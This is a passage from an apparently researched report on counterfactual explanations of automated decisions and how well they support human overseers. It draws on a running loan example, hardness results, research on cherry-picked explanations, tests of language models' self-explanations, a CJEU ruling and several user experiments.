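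Knowing which way a factor pushed is least useful for deciding whether to intervene, because it does not show whether the factor decided the case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues present a SHAP chart that attributes a rise of about 2.5% in one borrower's estimated risk of default to the size of the loan. A lender could not tell from the direction alone whether a smaller loan would have changed the decision. Suppose the officer thinks open accounts should never help anyone. Ben's four accounts added 20 points, and without them he would have scored 40 and gone to a person for review. Another applicant with the same debt and accounts but an income of 70,000 also gains 20 points, but scores 90 and would get the loan without any accounts.

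## Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual contrast can show whether a smaller debt would have got Ana the loan, which a direction doesn't. Software usually finds one by searching for the input most like Ana's that gets a different decision from the model. But many such contrasts can be true at once, and an overseer who sees only one may miss the one that matters.

### Searching for the nearest different outcome

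The usual method comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The explanation assumes everything else stays the same, and ideally it describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Nobody has to look inside the model to produce it, so a company can explain a decision without revealing trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people affected by decisions understand them, contest them and get a better result next time.

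Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the search as a minimization problem. The software looks for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(h(x ⊕ δ), y′) + λ × θ(δ)

- x is the original input, here Ana's income, debt and number of accounts.
- x ⊕ δ is the input after the change.
- h is the model, so h(x ⊕ δ) is its output for the changed input.
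- y′ is the output the questioner has in mind, which is the foil.
- ℓ, the *loss*, measures how far the model's output is from y′.
- θ measures the size or cost of the change.
- λ is a positive number that sets how heavily cost counts against missing the target.

Suppose the search may change only Ana's debt, in whole thousands, and the target score is 60. The search minimizes the squared distance from 60 plus λ times the number of thousands taken off her debt. With λ = 1, clearing the debt gives a score of 60 and a total of 0 + 15 = 15. Leaving a debt of 1,000 gives a score of 58 and a total of 4 + 14 = 18, so the search clears the debt. With λ = 8, the totals are 0 + 120 = 120 and 4 + 112 = 116, so the search leaves a debt of 1,000. At that debt, the model would refer Ana rather than approve her.

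A large λ can therefore produce a small change that doesn't reach the target. A common alternative is to consider only changes that reach the target and choose the smallest.

A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives the stated outcome for the changed input. It is *minimal* if no valid change is smaller by the chosen measure, and *irreducible* if no part of the change would have been enough to produce that outcome.

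### Ana's routes to approval

The table shows three changes that would have got Ana the loan. The last column counts each thousand and each account as one unit.

| Route | Income | Debt | Accounts | Score | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 70 | 15 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| No debt | 40 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 15 |
| Less debt and more accounts | 40 | 5 | 4 | 60 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

All three are valid. The third is the smallest change by this measure, but if one account counted as much as 5,000 of debt, the third's total would be 20 and clearing the debt would be the smallest change. If we counted only how many figures changed, the first two would tie.

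Whether the third route is irreducible depends on the definition. It is irreducible in the sense that Ana would need both Ben's debt and his accounts, since neither change is enough without the other. But Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a stricter test, in which no smaller set of features may be enough, whatever values they take. The third route fails that test because reducing Ana's debt to zero would be enough on its own. So the smallest change is not always irreducible in this stricter sense.

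Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since people can alter some of their circumstances more easily than others. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals. Holding everything else constant can also be unrealistic. If Ana's accounts are loans, paying them off might close them, and she would then not be approved.

The officer has other reasons to prefer one route over another. "She needed to earn 70,000" is unsurprising. The third route, in which Ana opens two more accounts, is odder and might prompt the officer to ask why that would change the model's decision.

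An officer may also want to know what would *not* have helped. A *semi-factual*, or "even if" explanation, gives a change that would have left the outcome the same: "Even if Ana had closed both accounts, the model would not have approved her." According to Artelt and colleagues, researchers have not agreed on what makes a good one. Some look for the smallest set of features that determines the outcome regardless of the others. For Ana, that set is her income and debt, because with those two figures the model would not approve her however many accounts she had. Others look for the largest change that makes no difference, such as "Even if Ana had owed only 1,000, the model would not have approved her." That would stop an officer from assuming that paying off most of the debt would be enough.

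An "even if" explanation also needs a foil. Closing both accounts would have got Ana a referral, so the first example would mislead an officer who had expected her to be referred.

### Who picks the answer

Because several answers are true at once, whoever chooses between them can hide something without lying. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. Bob tells Alice, a rejected applicant, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob says he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her the second answer.

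Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it does not rank first by the criterion that the provider is supposed to be using. A provider can avoid breaking this rule by choosing the criterion after seeing the possible explanations. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000, and any of five sets of changes would get her a loan. If the lender ranks them by how few features they alter, the best is to earn €28,000 and be a man. If it ranks them by distance, after putting all the features on a common scale, the best is to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older. Both rankings are reasonable, so a lender who has seen the list can choose the second and give an explanation that doesn't mention her sex.

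They then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider at this. They trained a model on the Adult dataset of American census records and generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a tool whose search is partly random. The simulated provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's code would have found nothing wrong after checking ten cases, but checking 100 would have exposed eight explanations that broke the stated rule.

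An auditor who doesn't know the random settings has even less information. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. A provider that hides something can therefore produce explanations that look better than an honest provider's.

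They recommend fixing the method, the ranking and the random settings in advance, preferably through standards for each industry. An auditor can then reproduce an explanation exactly, but can't tell from that whether the provider tried other settings and discarded the results.

### What a search can guarantee

An overseer can check that a counterfactual is valid by running the model once on the changed input. Checking that no smaller change would work is much harder, because the number of possible changes grows very quickly with the number of features.

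Artelt and colleagues reviewed proofs about how hard it is to find the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Fast algorithms can find it for a single decision tree or a simple linear classifier. For ordinary neural networks and combinations of many models, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

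Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a total close to the best possible one in Wachter and colleagues' formula. This is true even if "close" means within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of many decision trees, and models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours.

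These are worst-case results for yes-or-no inputs, and much less is known about continuous inputs such as income. Practical search methods often find useful explanations anyway, and Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. An officer who reads "the smallest change that would have brought approval" should probably take it to mean the smallest change the software found.

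Counterfactuals also differ in how much else can change while they remain true. Amgoud and Cooper show this with a program that decides where to take a friend. It always picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

Suppose the day is freezing, the friend likes reading, and the program picks the cinema. "If your friend had liked skiing, the program would have picked somewhere else" is true only because the day is freezing. On a mild day, the program would pick the cinema for a skier too. "If the day had been hot, the program would have picked somewhere else" is true whatever the friend likes. Amgoud and Cooper call the first kind of explanation *credulous* and the second *sceptical*, and find that nearly all existing tools produce credulous explanations.

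They also prove that no method can have all three of these desirable properties: always finding an answer, mentioning only values that differ from the actual ones, and guaranteeing the new outcome regardless of everything else.

All three of Ana's routes are credulous. For example, an income of 70,000 brings approval at her present debt and number of accounts, but with four accounts she would score only 50, which is too low for approval. A sceptical answer would be "If Ana had earned 60,000 and had no accounts, the model would have approved her, whatever she owed." This answer needs two changes, so a search for the fewest changes would miss it, but it would show the officer that debt doesn't count against applicants without accounts.

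Another form of counterfactual covers every alternative to a feature's actual value. If the program has picked the beach, "if it had not been hot, it would have picked somewhere else" covers both mild and freezing days. Such explanations are short, but often none exists. There is none for Ana, because the model would also have refused her at a debt of 16,000.

### Counterfactuals from language models

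A user can get a counterfactual from a language model without any search, by asking it what would have changed its answer. The reply may be wrong, because it is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models had three tasks:

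- predict whether someone earned over $50,000, from age and education;
- predict whether a house cost over $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors;
- predict whether someone had heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every one. From these they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it by giving the model the changed case in a new conversation.

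When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the counterfactuals were nearly always valid but far too large. All of o3's were valid, but on average they overshot the smallest change needed by 16% of the maximum possible distance on the income task, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the smallest possible change.

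When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the outcome. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The share of answers that exactly matched the smallest change rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues found that random variation in Llama's predictions was not the main cause of its invalid answers, because 91% of those on the income task stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the prompt. Poor arithmetic was not always the cause either, since o3 correctly identified which of four houses was closest to a given one every time. The reasoning of one DeepSeek model suggested another cause. In 30 examples that the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer and treated the task as a question about some other classifier. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised validity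 only from 21% to 23%.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) looks more encouraging. It tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, or whether one statement followed from another, and then edit the text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The table shows how often the edit changed the answer for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

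| Task | Llama-3, from 1 to 70 billion | Qwen-2.5, from 1.5 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% → 89.3% | 12.4% → 87.3% |
| Whether a statement follows | 19.8% → 88.5% | 51.4% → 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points in validity, which Kalyvas and colleagues call "faithfulness". The edited texts also stayed close to the originals. But the researchers did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results don't show that large models can find it. Their tasks may also have been easier, since a model can reverse a review's sentiment by replacing "dull" with "engaging", without knowing at what point its classification would change.

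The explanations looked better when the models first had to list the words behind their answer and then change only those. Their edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important. But the edits did not change the models' answers more reliably, and in many cases changed them less often.

All the models in the two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict their own behavior better. An overseer can test any single answer by running the model again with the suggested change. If the change works but looks excessive, like o3's enormous house, the overseer can also try smaller changes.

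### What the EU Court of Justice decided

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that people do have such a right.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An expert for the Viennese court hearing her case thought she should receive much more, including the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor.

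According to Mondaq's legal commentary *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held that a company must explain in simple terms the criteria it relied on, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Providing an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough. For profiling such as credit scoring, it "may be sufficient" to explain how different data would have changed the result.

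So the Court accepts counterfactual explanations but does not require them. The ruling also concerns the person affected, not the overseer. Its purpose, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is to let that person "understand and challenge the automated decision". A lender could still describe a single variation that gives the applicant nothing to challenge.

### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

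Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask how well counterfactuals help people contest decisions. By *contestability* they mean giving someone information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. They distinguish this from *recourse*, or advice on getting a better decision next time.

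Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. A rejected applicant has strong grounds for complaint if the employer's system would have offered him an interview had he been white. But he may never learn this. A search for the smallest change might report only that he needed one more year of experience, and a tool designed to give practical advice would leave out race because he cannot change it. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, whether or not it describes the smallest change.

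Finding that counterfactual can take many attempts. A system might reject a woman who isn't white when changing only her race or only her sex would not have changed the decision, but changing both would have. Someone has to test combinations of forbidden features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

People can spot other errors only if they have the right background knowledge. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. This pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he or somebody else connects his disorder to the effect of diet on iron.

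Counterfactuals are a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose Ana owes 12,000 but the bank has recorded 15,000. If the bank tells her that she would have got a referral with a debt of 12,500 or less, she will see that something is wrong. If it tells her instead that she needed an income of 45,000, which is also true given the recorded figures, she won't notice the mistake. Huang and Grote point out that it would be simpler to ask applicants to check their records.

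Their main proposal is to let people test their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. They would limit the number of attempts, because someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information.

A bank has less reason to impose that limit on its own loan officer. An officer who can rerun the model doesn't have to depend on whoever chose the explanation. The officer can try Ana's application with a corrected debt, or with no accounts and an enormous debt, but has to think of these tests first.

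## Experiments that compare the kinds of explanation

A counterfactual contrast gives a loan officer more information than the name of a factor or the direction of its effect, but researchers often haven't tested whether people can use it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21% tested them on users.

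Some experiments with users record how much people say they like or trust an explanation. Others test whether people understand it, or whether it helps them predict the system or make better decisions. The same explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Predicting what a system will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two AI models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census records to estimate whether someone earned more than $50,000.

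In one test, participants studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and had to predict the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. This second test measures *counterfactual simulatability*, how much an explanation helps someone predict a system's behaviour on changed inputs. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, because otherwise participants could have done well just by working out the true answer.

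Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gave signed weights, which are directional claims, and Anchor gave an if-then rule. A third method gave a counterfactual contrast by showing, edit by edit, how to turn the case into one that got the opposite output. The fourth gave a similar case from a stored set, and the fifth combined the other four.

On the census data, participants were right 71% of the time before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The counterfactual edits raised it by five points, which was not significant. No method clearly helped with the film reviews. When participants had to predict the effect of a change, only the similar cases helped significantly, adding 9.5 points, while the counterfactual edits added 2.5.

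That last figure is surprising, since the edits showed people how a change could reverse an output. But seeing one change that reverses an output doesn't tell people what a different change would do, which was Buijsman's complaint about single counterfactuals. The study is too small to rank the methods. It averaged about four participants per combination of method and dataset, and only two of its 20 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about one.

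Warren and colleagues tested simpler explanations on 127 people. Participants used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the units they had drunk, how long they had been drinking, their weight, their sex and whether they had eaten. In training, participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 people, and after each guess they saw the right answer with a message that depended on their group. One group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", which names a factor and gives its exact value. A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

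| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group. The causal group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. This is evidence that counterfactual explanations are better than no explanation, but not that they are better than naming the factor. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for people in such experiments, treats "counterfactual, then causal, then control" as the human result that a model should reproduce. Warren and colleagues found that order as an overall trend, but the difference between each group and the next was not significant by itself.

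All three groups did rather badly, given that random guessing between "over" and "under" would be right half the time. Participants did clearly better with inputs that have only two values, such as sex or a full stomach, than with quantities such as weight. Between training and testing they improved only on the two-valued inputs, whichever message they had read. Loan officers deal mostly with quantities, including income and debt.

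*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares explanations that list weighted factors with explanations written as decision-tree rules. Users were less accurate on counterfactual tasks than at predicting an output from its inputs, because the counterfactual tasks required them to reason backwards. This is a reason to have software work out the counterfactual. An officer who knows each factor's weight could in principle calculate what would have got Ana a referral, but many people would get it wrong.

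### Liking an explanation

Warren and colleagues' participants liked and trusted the counterfactual messages significantly more than the causal ones, but their predictions were not significantly better. The app was the same for everyone, so the difference in trust came from the wording. Warren and colleagues suggest that people were dissatisfied with "because he drank 4 units" because it repeated a figure already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual gave them a new one.

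Trust that comes from wording can be dangerous. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who received contrastive rules said they understood the app better than people who received no explanation, but they were no better at predicting it and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. An overseer in that position would feel well informed while approving errors.

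Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation would help someone anticipate the effect of a change. Participants rated the combined explanation among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

People also don't always prefer contrastive explanations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six explanations that differed in how they drew a contrast and how much information they included. The contrastive ones were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, and preferences depended on the person and the context. People may well ask contrastive questions, as Miller found in his survey, without preferring contrastive answers from software. The messages in the alcohol study were also unusually simple, each a single sentence about a single change.

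### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Someone who understands an explanation may still draw conclusions it does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK for both understanding and unsupported conclusions. Of these participants, 79% knew little or nothing about machine learning.

Participants read about an AI model that used seven measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI), to classify people as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. For about half of the participants the model was a decision tree, and for the rest it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Both models are simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate, so they could attribute any misreading to the reader.

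Each participant saw four explanations in random order, each about a different patient and disease:

- an *importance chart*, with bars showing how heavily the model relied on each measurement overall;
- a *decision surface*, a map of how the prediction for one person would change if two of the measurements changed;
- a *counterfactual*, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk if the person's glucose had been 150 and their BMI 30;
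- the *model's structure*, meaning the full tree or the formula with its weights.

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed. The other was about something it left open, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the importance chart, one statement was that the model used all seven measurements and that glucose was the most important. Another was that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not infer this from the chart, because its bars show how important each measurement is but not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

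| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Model's structure | 50% |

People did much worse on questions the explanations did not answer. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly answered that they could not tell, significantly worse with the other three, and worst with importance charts. Many people who saw an importance chart, which only named the factors, inferred the direction of each factor's effect without noticing. With counterfactuals and decision surfaces, people tended to assume that the measurements mentioned were the ones that mattered most. An officer who reads that Ana would have got a referral with one fewer account could make the same mistake and conclude that the decision depended mainly on her accounts.

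Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. On questions about what an explanation showed, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. But on questions about what it left open, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were on average more confident than people who realised they could not tell. This difference was significant for importance charts and for the model's structure, but not for the other two kinds of explanation. People who scored well on what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. An officer's confidence, or a good score on a comprehension quiz, would therefore be a poor sign that the officer knows the limits of an explanation.

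Participants read too much into importance charts and decision surfaces, which were among the explanations they found easiest to understand. They were more careful with counterfactuals, which they found harder to understand and least satisfying in their amount of detail.

The counterfactual's advantage may be smaller than it looks. A person confused by an explanation might answer "cannot infer" to everything, which would lower their score on what it shows and raise their score on what it omits. That probably accounts for only part of the result, because participants understood the model's structure just as badly as the counterfactual and still over-read it more. Participants were also reluctant to choose "cannot infer", choosing it fewer than two times in eight on average, although it was right four times. Some of the over-reading may therefore come from a habit of giving definite answers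 to quiz questions, which an overseer free to say "I don't know" might not share. The explanations also differed in format, since the counterfactual was a sentence and two of the others were pictures.

Xuan and colleagues recommend combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as an importance chart and a counterfactual. They doubt that designers can list everything an explanation omits, or that users would apply such a list correctly. This doubt is relevant to the Explanation Cards that Günther and colleagues proposed. Xuan and colleagues did not test either remedy. People liked Hase and Bansal's combined explanation but did not clearly learn from it, which suggests that adding information will not be enough by itself.

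### Making decisions with an AI's advice

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation on a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. In the familiar task, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the unfamiliar task, 561 people predicted whether the main tree species in an area was spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the importance of each feature, its signed contribution, similar cases, or counterfactuals.

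Wang and Yin tested whether an explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it only when trust was warranted. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. In a 2022 follow-up, signed contributions met more of these aims when people knew something about the subject, probably because a sign is most useful to someone who already expects it to be positive or negative. Doctors could spot the wrong sign on asthma in the pneumonia model, but someone who knows nothing about forests would not be surprised by either sign on an area's altitude.

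Partly because of that result, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, expected signed contributions to lead to the most accurate loan decisions. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in it, and its general accuracy. Four more groups also saw one kind of explanation each: SHAP contributions, an Anchor rule, three counterfactuals from DiCE, or three similar applications. The AI's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight cases.

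No kind of explanation improved accuracy enough to pass the threshold that Cau and Spano had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, followed by signed contributions, although participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated benefit of counterfactuals almost disappeared when the AI was right, which suggests that they mainly helped people resist bad advice. That would make them useful to an overseer, but the analysis included only three wrong recommendations.

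The AI's stated confidence had a much stronger effect than any explanation. People followed recommendations more often when the AI reported high confidence, and it reported high confidence in two of its three mistakes. As a result, participants who saw the AI's advice followed it about 77% of the time when it was wrong and about 69% when it was right.

A counterfactual may work better if it gives a range. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value, and counterfactuals with an interval, in a task about house prices. For Ana, "a debt of 12,000" would be a single value and "a debt of 12,500 or less" an interval. Only the people who saw intervals understood the model significantly better than people who saw no explanation. This result fits the philosophers' case for proportional descriptions, but the three kinds of explanation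 did not differ significantly. In one part of the experiment, people who saw intervals also relied on the AI more than people without explanations did, which helps only if the AI is usually right.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied other forms of support, and separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. This was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the areas that most affected the AI's score. (The heatmap is a visual form of factor naming, because it marks an area without showing which way it pushed the score.)

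Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when students saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In a second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles in five groups of 20. Those who worked alone got 25% right, and those with AI support got between 54% and 61%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw only the answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

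A third experiment, with 80 students, used ten logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI answered six of them correctly.

| Support | Overall accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
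| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the language model's explanations clearly helped. The students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI's 60%, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. They add that the tasks differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause.

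Another reason may be that an explanation of an LSAT answer argues that the answer is correct, while the explanations in the loan study describe how the model reached its recommendation. A student can check each step of the argument against the question. A description of how the model reached its recommendation can be accurate even when the recommendation is bad, so an officer who learns that Ana was refused because of her debt still has to judge whether the debt justified the refusal.

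### Showing people a model's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overseers decide more fairly after learning how a model is biased. The participants, 48 Americans with no special expertise, granted or denied parole to people whose profiles showed their criminal record, age, sex, race and photograph. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with those recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the overall bias, with a bar for each feature's contribution. These are directional claims about the model in general, not about the case at hand.

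Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured fairness by the gap in a participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, or between men and women, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. Both gaps shrank significantly, mainly compared with the decisions people made alone. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

A problem with this result is that a gap measured over fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance, and participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time will often get, say, three out of four right for one group and two out of four for the other, a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table gives the average gap such a person would show.

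| Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and charts (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance without any bias | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The measured gaps very closely match the pattern expected by chance. Daish and colleagues say they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition when they ran a simulation beforehand, but judging by the arithmetic, those unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. The experiment would need equal numbers to show that the charts made anyone fairer.

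The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the AI's recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them. But the charts could not have helped anyone pick out the mistakes, because the researchers had simulated both the recommendations and the charts. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and a chart showing strong bias was no more likely to accompany a wrong one. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

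### From lay participants to trained overseers

Few participants in these experiments resembled a loan officer or a radiologist. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience with loan decisions at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Wang and Yin's results suggest that knowledge of the subject matters, because the same explanations had different effects when people knew the subject better. A loan officer who understands how debt usually affects risk may get more from a signed contribution than the participants in the loan study did.

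Technical training probably helps people understand an explanation more than it helps them avoid over-reading it. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with a background in science or technology were better at understanding what an explanation showed, but not significantly better at recognising what it left out. More educated people were somewhat better at both. Only seven of the 200 participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the study can't show how specialists would do. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with human-resources and banking professionals showed that professional experience is no guarantee either.

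The models were also simpler than many that overseers work with. The alcohol app used a standard formula with five inputs, and Xuan and colleagues chose models whose explanations they knew to be accurate. People who misread an accurate explanation of a simple model are unlikely to do better with an approximate explanation of a complicated one. The size of any benefit is harder to generalize to overseers. Participants saw between eight and about 80 decisions, while an overseer may see thousands from the same system and so has far more opportunity to learn the patterns in its decisions.

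On the other hand, these AI systems made mistakes often, in three of eight loan cases, four of ten puzzles and half of the parole recommendations. If a real system errs once in 200 cases, its overseer has much less reason to stay alert and may catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did. Participants also never had to say what was wrong with a model or how to fix it, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about which explanations help with repair.

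Most of these experiments also avoided the problem of choosing a foil. If a driver can only be over or under the limit, anyone surprised by one verdict must have expected the other. Ana's officer, however, had more than one possible foil. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did build explanations around the answer a person was likely to have in mind.

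## Explaining against what the overseer expected or asked for

A loan officer who asks why the model refused Ana rarely adds "rather than referring her to a person". The software can ask the officer for this unstated alternative, called the foil, guess it, or give an answer that covers several foils. Researchers have tried all three. When an overseer reviews work that an AI did on request, the request can serve as the foil.

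### Which alternative people assume

People have to guess each other's foils too. To find out how they do it, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 American adults 15 very short stories, made up of five scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. About a quarter of the participants had to choose what the questioner meant:

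- why Sally, instead of Frank, opened the window;
- why she opened it instead of leaving it closed;
- why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

The other participants judged the same alternatives without seeing the question. Depending on their group, they chose what could happen next (before learning what Sally did), which alternative was closest to what she did, or what could have happened instead.

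Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted which foil people assumed. They accounted for 67% of the variation in how often people chose each foil, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectations.

One version of the story shows why it matters to know the outcome. Only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than the air inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anyone acts, Frank seems the most likely to do something. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that once Sally has opened the window, readers may infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. It then seems odd that she chose the window over the air conditioning.

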